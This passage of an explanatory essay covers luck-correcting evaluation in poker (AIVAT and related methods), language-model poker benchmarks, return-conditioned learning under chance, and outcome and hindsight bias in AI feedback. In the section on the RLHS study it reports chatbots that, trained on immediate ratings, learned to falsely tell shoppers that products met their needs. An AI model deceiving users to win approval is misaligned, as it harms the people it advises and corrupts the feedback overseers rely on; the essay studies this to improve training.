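where $v$ is the number of chips won, $w$ is the second quantity, $\omega$ is its average and $c$ is a constant. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its original size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. If the correlation were 0.9, only 19% of the variance would remain, and a match would need about a fifth as many hands.

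A method from 2006 called DIVAT applies this idea to each card in a hand. It needs an estimate $u$ of what a player's position is worth after any card that might come. For each card, it subtracts the difference between the estimate for the actual card and the average estimate over all possible cards:

$$\text{corrected result} = \text{chips won} - \sum_{\text{cards}} \big(u(\text{actual card}) - \mathbb{E}[u(\text{card})]\big).$$

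DIVAT bases its estimates on an assumed strategy for every player. MIVAT, from 2009, can use estimates from any source, including ones learned from past hands.

The corrected result is right on average even if the estimates are inaccurate. The table shows what happens in the all-in pot with good, mediocre and absurd estimates.

| Estimated value of a win / a loss | Corrected win | Corrected loss | Average | Standard deviation |
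|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 / −100 (exact) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 / −50 (too small) | 80 | −20 | 60 | 40 |
| −100 / 100 (backwards) | 140 | −260 | 60 | 160 |

The average is always 60 because each correction is the difference between an estimate and its own average. Weighted by the true odds, these differences cancel, whatever the estimates are. This cancellation is the central idea of the proof that the method is *unbiased*, meaning right on average. A bad estimate can make the results noisier, but it can't make a losing player look like a winner in the long run. Burch and colleagues value unbiasedness because it stops players from raising their scores by adapting their play to the scoring method.

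### What AIVAT adds

MIVAT corrects for the luck of the cards but not for two other kinds of luck. AIVAT ("action-informed value assessment tool") removes some of both by using the program's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. It does not require the opponent's strategy, so it suits matches against people.

One of these kinds of luck is which private cards the program was dealt. Suppose the program bets on every round and loses with a pair of tens. It might have bet the same way with aces, and the opponent, who could not see its cards, would have responded the same way. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the program could have held, giving more weight to the hands it was more likely to bet this way.

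The other source of luck is the program's own random choice of action. If calling on the river is worth 10 chips and folding is worth 0, a program that calls half the time has a strategy worth 5 chips. AIVAT subtracts 5 chips when the program calls and adds 5 when it folds. These corrections also average zero, so the whole estimate remains unbiased.

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands in which a hold'em program played against itself. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations.

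| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 67% |
| MIVAT, averaged over the program's possible hands | 8.0 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten, even though its value estimates came from a crude simplification of hold'em that did not distinguish between most card situations. If it had worked as well for Claudico's match, the professionals' lead would have been more than six standard errors from zero.

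Better value estimates can remove nearly all the luck. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research, Burch and colleagues had almost exact values for a program playing against itself, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. When one side called or raised at random, the same values were less accurate, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

To use AIVAT for training, a designer would have to leave out the correction for the program's choice of action. That correction is useful for comparing whole strategies, but it scores both the call and the fold on the river at 5. Feedback on the call should remove the luck of the cards but keep the 10 chips.

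### Pluribus lost chips but was winning

In another match against professionals, the program Libratus beat four players over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, according to Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Schmid helped develop both DeepStack and AIVAT, which researchers used to evaluate DeepStack's play.

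The most striking use of AIVAT was for Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em that faced five professionals at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After the correction, it had won 4.8 per 100, with a standard error of 2.5. (Poker papers often write this as 48 mbb per hand, where an mbb is a thousandth of a big blind.)

The two results are compatible. The chip count was less than one standard error from zero, too close to tell whether Pluribus was winning or losing. The corrected result was almost two standard errors above zero, which is statistically significant in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning. This is good evidence that Pluribus was the better player, though the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

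### When the value estimate has seen the results

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the value estimates were fixed before anyone saw the results. Kim and Sandholm broke this assumption by adjusting the estimates to make the corrected results of Pluribus's hands vary as little as possible, then applying them to those same hands. All 14 players, Pluribus and 13 professionals, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. They can't all have won, since one player's gain is another's loss. Poker players consider even 10 big blinds per 100 hands an immense win rate.

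Kim and Sandholm could also make any of the players appear to have won or lost by an overwhelmingly significant margin, depending on which set of estimates they used.

In the all-in pot, someone who already knows that the favourite won can use this trick by valuing a win at −4,750 chips and a loss at +4,750, which makes the corrected result +2,000 chips. A loss would have counted as −7,700, which keeps the average at 60, but the −7,700 never appears because the loss didn't happen. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, and they stress that the original Pluribus results were correct.

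A trainer who estimates the odds after seeing the last card runs a similar risk. If the call won, the trainer may decide that it was always likely to win, and the estimate will still include the luck it was supposed to remove.

Kim and Sandholm also reduced the number of hands needed by giving more weight to hands with more certain corrections. To make this possible, their value function outputs an uncertainty with each estimate. On the Pluribus data, the weighting lowered the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, so the same precision takes 43% fewer hands.

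Kim and Sandholm compared their unequally weighted estimates with the same estimates weighted equally, which did worse than no correction at all. Counting chips alone gave a standard error of 8.8, and their method reduced that by about 27%. They could not match AIVAT's 2.5 because they did not have Pluribus's strategy and could correct only for the cards. Unequal weights can also introduce bias, although they estimated it to be small here.

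### Two poker tests for language models

Testing language models at poker is expensive because every decision incurs a charge. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results, so it needed fewer hands. Its system analyses the position with fixed rules, gives the model relevant advice written by expert players and narrows its choice of actions. Each model played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The table shows the results in big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors.

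| Model | Ordinary instructions | With PokerSkill | Improvement, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 1.2 |

These hands are enough to show that the system helped the first two models. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, but its result taken alone could be luck. There are too few hands to rank the models that used PokerSkill, and Li and colleagues say the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is not significant. The fixed rules scored −13.2 ± 1.9 without a language model, so GPT-5.5 clearly improved on them, but the evidence that the two Claude models did is weaker.

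*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also used 5,000 hands but ranked six models by chips won, without correcting for luck. All six played 500 hands at each of ten tables. Gemini 3 Flash came first with an average of 31.8 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 27.9 and GPT-5 mini with 22.2.

The standard deviations across tables were 42.4, 53.5 and 71.3. Dividing by the square root of ten gives standard errors of about 13, 17 and 23. Gemini 3 Flash probably made a profit against this group, but GPT-5 mini's profit was only about one standard error above zero. The order of the three could easily be due to luck. If their results were independent, separating first from third place by two standard errors would take about 300 tables, or 150,000 hands.

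Without a correction for luck, results from 5,000 poker hands can put the weaker player ahead, as Provost and colleagues' data show. In chips won, GPT-5.4 beat the superhuman program GTO Wizard AI by 29 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat it by 21. After the correction, the two language models lost by 18 and 20, respectively.

A large lead can still show up in a small sample. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 short tournaments, totaling only 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 finished about three standard errors above zero, but Grok 4, which came second in chips, finished about one standard error above.

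Another option is to play far more hands and give both sides the same cards. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 two-player hands, with each deal played twice and the seats swapped the second time. This removes some of the luck without needing a value estimate, although the hands diverge once the players act differently. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 54.

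GPT-5 mini came last, losing 95 per 100, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 19. Both had made a profit in Yue and colleagues' test. The two tests used different opponents and numbers of players, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the larger test gives much firmer evidence about how these models play against one opponent.

### Strong play without a trainer

Like GTO Wizard AI, the programs that beat professionals learned without a human trainer. Most rely on *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which a program plays against itself. For each action in each situation, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than its strategy did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones. If calling has a total of 30 and raising has 10, it calls three quarters of the time.

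In a two-player game, the program's average strategy over all these rounds approaches equilibrium. Schmid explains that an equilibrium strategy is appealing because a player who uses it and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average against anyone.

These programs need a lot of computing power. Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours, according to Li and colleagues, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. DeepStack does much of its calculation during the hand, looking a limited distance ahead and using a neural network to estimate what later positions are worth.

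### Solver prices as feedback

Players now study with similar software. A solver shows the expected value of each action in a given position and how often an equilibrium strategy uses it, so a player can check a decision without relying on how the hand ended. GTO Wizard sells such solvers. Li and colleagues describe players spending months memorising which starting hands to raise, call or fold.

Such values could give a trainer much of what the earlier experiments lacked. A trainer who saw −730 next to the call with the nine and eight could press "bad" even after the seven arrived, and could tell from the size of the number that the call was a much worse mistake than folding on the river. People do respond to such information, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when they showed participants computed regret.

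But a solver's estimate of an action's value depends on the strategy it assumes for the opponent. If the agent's hand in the river example beats only bluffs, an equilibrium opponent would be bluffing 25% of the time, and the solver would value the call at zero. This opponent bluffs slightly more often, so the call is actually worth 10 chips. A trainer who had noticed this habit could correct the estimate.

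A trainer also can't tell from expected values whether an agent mixes equally good actions in the right proportions. To check that, the trainer would need the solver's frequencies too, and would have to judge many decisions together.

If the agent learned directly from the values the solver assigns to actions, a human trainer would be useful mainly for what those values leave out, such as the habits of a particular opponent.

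### Where the odds are unknown

Schmid notes that AIVAT can evaluate play in any game, not just poker. But it requires the probability of each chance event, and it removes more luck when the estimates of each position's value are accurate. In poker, the probabilities follow from the 52-card deck, and the estimates come from self-play.

Luck is harder to remove from medical results than from poker results, because doctors rarely know a patient's exact odds and can't repeat an operation on the same patient under the same conditions. In Baron and Hershey's story, 8% of patients die from the bypass operation, but a real patient may be frailer or healthier than average, and the surgeon may not know by how much. A company launching a new product may know even less about its odds if it has no similar launches to estimate them from.

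Wrong odds do more damage than wrong values. If someone believes the favourite in the all-in pot has a 90% chance of winning when the true chance is 80%, the corrected result is 80 chips whether the favourite wins or loses. The result looks exact because it no longer varies, but it is 20 chips too high, and playing more hands will not reveal the error. Similarly, a hospital that corrected its surgeons' results with risk estimates that were too high would make every surgeon look better than they were, especially those whose patients' risks were most exaggerated.

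## Agents and language models that learn from lucky results

An agent that cannot calculate the odds can still learn from records of how earlier games ended. It needs no trainer to do this, but luck can mislead it directly, because some of the best results in the records followed bad decisions.

### Copying runs that ended well

In one popular method, a program is trained on recorded runs to predict which action usually came next in runs that ended with a given total reward. To make it play well, the user specifies a high total, and the program takes the action that usually preceded such totals. Decision Transformer is the best-known program of this kind.

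Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how the method fails when rewards depend on chance. In their simplest task, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Suppose the records contain 300 runs, with 100 for each action. All 100 safe runs earned 1, and so did about 50 of the runs with that gamble. An agent that copies the runs that earned 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average of

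$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

More data does not help, because the larger set contains the same mixture. Asking for a reward of 1 removes every run in which the gamble lost, so the agent learns only from runs in which the gamble won.

The same thing would happen with the nine and eight. Every run that gained 2,000 chips was a call, so an agent asked to gain 2,000 chips would always call and lose 730 chips on average. Copying the winning runs makes the agent reckless, whereas the two-button trainer made it too timid on the river.

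Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent of this kind can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about how chance fell. If $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $I$ the quantity the user asks for and $z$ its target value, the condition is

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\, I=z).$$

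With the nine and eight, the probability of a seven after a call is 9%, but among calls that gained 2,000 chips it is 100%, so the condition fails.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's actual reward with the average reward of similar runs. It first sorts the runs into groups using two neural networks trained against each other. One network is trained to predict what the environment will do next, with the group label as one of its inputs. The other assigns the labels, and is trained to choose ones that help identify the agent's actions but don't improve the first network's predictions. ESPER then calculates the average reward in each group and trains the agent to choose the actions taken in runs with a given average. In the gambling task, each group could contain the runs in which the agent took one particular action, so only the safe action would have an average of 1.

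Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on Connect Four and a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column. One player in the records always dropped its pieces there, which works only if the opponent doesn't block it. The table gives the best average score each method reached, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established method that estimates the value of each action.

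| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

(For Decision Transformer in Connect Four, the paper's text instead gives a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games.)

In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of data than with a twentieth as many. On the gambling task, CQL learned from the same records and scored perfectly, which confirms that the fault lies in copying successful runs. ESPER, however, needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and training its two opposed networks can be unstable. In hold'em, it would also have to treat the opponent's decisions as partly chance, and would need enough similar hands in each group for the luck to average out.

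### Lessons written after a failure

Many programs built on language models now learn by having the model write itself a short lesson after a task and read it before the next attempt. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether chance outcomes influence later decisions through these lessons.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task had two tools that cost the same. In a log of hundreds of earlier runs, one tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had picked either the better or the worse tool, and the run had either succeeded or failed with a temporary error, giving the four combinations of decision and outcome that Otto named. A model read the script and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model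 then received the full log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and chose a tool.

The right answer is easy to work out from the log. In one sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

Across 11 models, after the better tool failed by chance, sessions that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note instead. Both groups knew about the failure, so knowing about it was not enough to mislead them. The lesson alone was not enough either, because sessions that read it after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

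A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect, although bad luck had led these models to abandon the better one. Sessions that had read a lesson from the lucky success chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may be responsible. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which presupposes a mistake. The scripts could also have contributed, since the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

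Part of the 11.6% may be reasonable caution. Half the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and in those the lessons raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the rate rose by about 18 points, but there it could be reasonable to avoid a tool that had just failed, because it might still be broken.

Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added a note to ReasoningBank's instructions, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The second used one set of instructions for both successes and failures, and told the model it could say that nothing needed to change. The average rate of choosing the worse tool fell to 7.5% with the first remedy and 3.1% with the second. The table gives the rates after a chance failure for the six models that the lessons affected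 most.

| Model | Standard lesson | Asked to judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

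Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, whether they had read the standard lesson or the irrelevant note. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and a hold'em player should reason the same way about a good call that loses.

The experiment favoured the models because they could check each lesson against a long log. A poker agent that kept only its lessons could not do this. Every failure in the experiment was also temporary, so Nakayashiki did not test whether an instruction that stops a model from overreacting to bad luck might also stop it from noticing that a tool has really broken.

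### Language models as judges

Language models now often give the feedback that people used to give, so their biases matter. Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems once it has happened, while outcome bias changes how good the decision seems. Suppose a judge sees the river call lose. With hindsight bias, the judge might put the call's chance of winning at 20%, below the break-even point, instead of 30%, so the call would look like a mistake. With outcome bias alone, the judge would still estimate 30% but would rate the call lower.

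Older models showed clear hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave 20 models pairs of management problems and scored the difference between their answers from −1 to 1. All 20 scored above zero for hindsight bias, with an average of 0.33. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychological experiments with four models, including GPT-4. In the experiment on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, the models showed a much larger effect than people do, according to Nakayashiki.

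Recent models do better, at least when told to ignore the result. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely certain outcomes were in 90 everyday situations. Some sessions gave the model the actual outcome first, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. In those sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than they did without the outcome, the opposite of hindsight bias. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given the outcome without the instruction, its estimates were about 4 points higher than with it. The situations came from a public dataset, so they may have been in the models' training data.

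These experiments did not test outcome bias, which would require a model to rate the same decision after a good result and after a bad one. Malberg and colleagues did not include it among their 30 biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, but not for outcome bias or hindsight bias. Nakayashiki's experiment comes closest, but it measured what a model did next, not how it rated the earlier decision.

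Human judges cannot forget a card after seeing it, but a designer can start a fresh session with a language model and show it only the hand up to the moment of the call. This removes outcome bias even if the model is prone to it.

### What PokerGPT learned from

Huang and colleagues describe PokerGPT, a hold'em program, as using reinforcement learning from human feedback. It took its reward labels from the win rates of online players. These labels could separate skill from luck only if the win rates reflected skill.

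Huang and colleagues started with more than a million recorded games, kept those in which players showed their cards at the end, and removed players with too few games. For one comparison they grouped the players by win rate, and the top group won more than 1,500 mbb per hand (150 big blinds per 100 hands), about thirty times the rate of a strong professional. Luck probably accounts for much of that rate, although the records include games with a five-cent big blind, where opponents may be weak. If results have a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, as in the computer matches described earlier, a player with no advantage has a 16% chance of winning at least 1,500 mbb per hand over 75 hands and almost no chance over 1,000. The value of the labels therefore depends heavily on how many hands each player had played.

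Win rates may still identify better players on average, even though they exaggerate how good the winners are. Versions of the model trained on players with higher win rates did better against Slumbot, another poker program. The version trained on the top group won 122 big blinds per 100 hands, while the one trained on losing players lost 57. The choice of hands also distorts the training data. A successful bluff usually ends the hand before anyone shows cards, so the data contains many failed bluffs and few successful ones.

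In the main test, PokerGPT beat Slumbot by 15.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Huang and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.9, but with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error would be about 13 big blinds per 100 hands, so the win could easily be luck. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 122 in the other comparison.

A player's good and bad actions all get the same label, so the program could learn that a particular call was good only from examples of many players in similar situations, where the better players called more often.

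### When seeing the consequences helps

Hiding results from evaluators is not always right. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that feedback on chatbots improved when evaluators learned what happened after a conversation. The chatbots advised shoppers who could not see the products' features, so a shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask about it.

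The evaluator in training was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. When it rated each conversation as soon as it ended, the chatbots learned to please shoppers by falsely claiming that products met their needs, and satisfaction rose while the shoppers' actual benefit fell. Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and told the evaluator whether the product met the requirement before asking for a rating.

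Liang and colleagues tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people. They scored each purchase −1 if the product failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met it at the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
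| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so immediate ratings could not have revealed which one was misleading them.

The outcome helped the evaluator catch false claims because it revealed whether the television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot usually had that information when it gave its advice. A seven on the river, by contrast, is a matter of luck, since the agent had no way to predict it when it called.

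An evaluator should therefore learn every relevant fact that the agent had, even if it comes to light only after the decision, but not how later chance events turned out. Both can arrive late, so timing is a poor guide to what the evaluator should see. In Liang and colleagues' study, the chatbot's information left a feature of some products unspecified. A chatbot that admitted this could still get a low rating if the shopper took the risk and was unlucky.

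Simulation can avoid this problem too. In theory, the objective of Liang and colleagues' method is the average benefit over all the outcomes a simulator might produce, so luck cancels out if ratings rise in proportion to the benefit. Ratings that only record whether the evaluator is pleased would bring back the bias of win-or-lose approval.

### Scoring forecasts

Weather forecasters also have their work judged by chance events, but they have a scoring method that rewards honesty. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not, and lower is better. When the true probability is $q$, the average score is

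$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if, as here, forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe.

Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who correctly gave the river call a 30% chance of winning would have an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but forecasting 0% would reduce it to 0.3. This rule pushes forecasters towards certainty, much as win-or-lose approval pushes the agent towards folding.

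Luck still affects the score of a single forecast under a proper scoring rule. The river call loses 70% of the time, and each time it does, someone who gave it a 10% chance of winning gets a better Brier score than someone who gave it 30%. Over many hands, though, the 30% forecast has the lower and therefore better average score, 0.21 compared with 0.25.

The designer of a hold'em program could use this by asking the trainer how likely a call is to win instead of whether it was good. For example, before the players show their cards, the trainer might estimate a 30% chance of winning, and the program would combine this with the stakes to value the call at 10 chips. The designer could use the Brier score to judge how far to trust the trainer's estimates.

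The check is slow, taking about 336 hands at the usual two standard errors to distinguish a trainer who says 30% from one who says 20% and would therefore fold. The chip counter needed the same number of hands, but they all had to repeat the same situation, while the designer can pool forecasts from different hands. The designer would also have to reveal the opponent's cards after folds to check the trainer's estimates for those hands.

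### Advice and medicine

In medicine, bad outcomes can reflect both luck and facts that someone could have known. If a patient dies from an operation that kills 8% of patients, the death alone is weak evidence against the decision to operate. But a broken wrist that heals badly because a doctor overlooked the fracture on the first X-ray does reveal a mistake. A reviewer could judge the doctor on the evidence available at the time by looking at the X-ray without knowing how the patient fared.

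That is harder to arrange when the evidence comes from records that people compiled later. Developers often test medical AI on cases built from hospital files, and whoever selects the details may already know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to audit how such cases are built and the simulators that play the patients. Nakayashiki also cites a study in which language models' judgements shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline. Stopping the record at the moment of decision would prevent this only if the earlier entries contain no information learned afterwards.

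Similarly, a client who rates a financial adviser at the end of a bad year may be reacting to the discovery of hidden fees or to a fall in the market. The adviser deserves blame for hiding a fund's fees, but a market fall is poor evidence that a diversified fund was bad advice. Asking separately whether the adviser described the fees and risks accurately would give cleaner feedback than a single satisfaction score.

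Doctors and advisers could also record probabilities before they act. A surgeon, for example, could estimate each patient's chance of surviving an operation, and Brier scores over many patients would show whether those estimates deserve trust. The scores would not show whether the surgeon was right to refuse other patients, because nobody finds out how those operations would have gone, just as a player who folds never finds out what a call would have paid.
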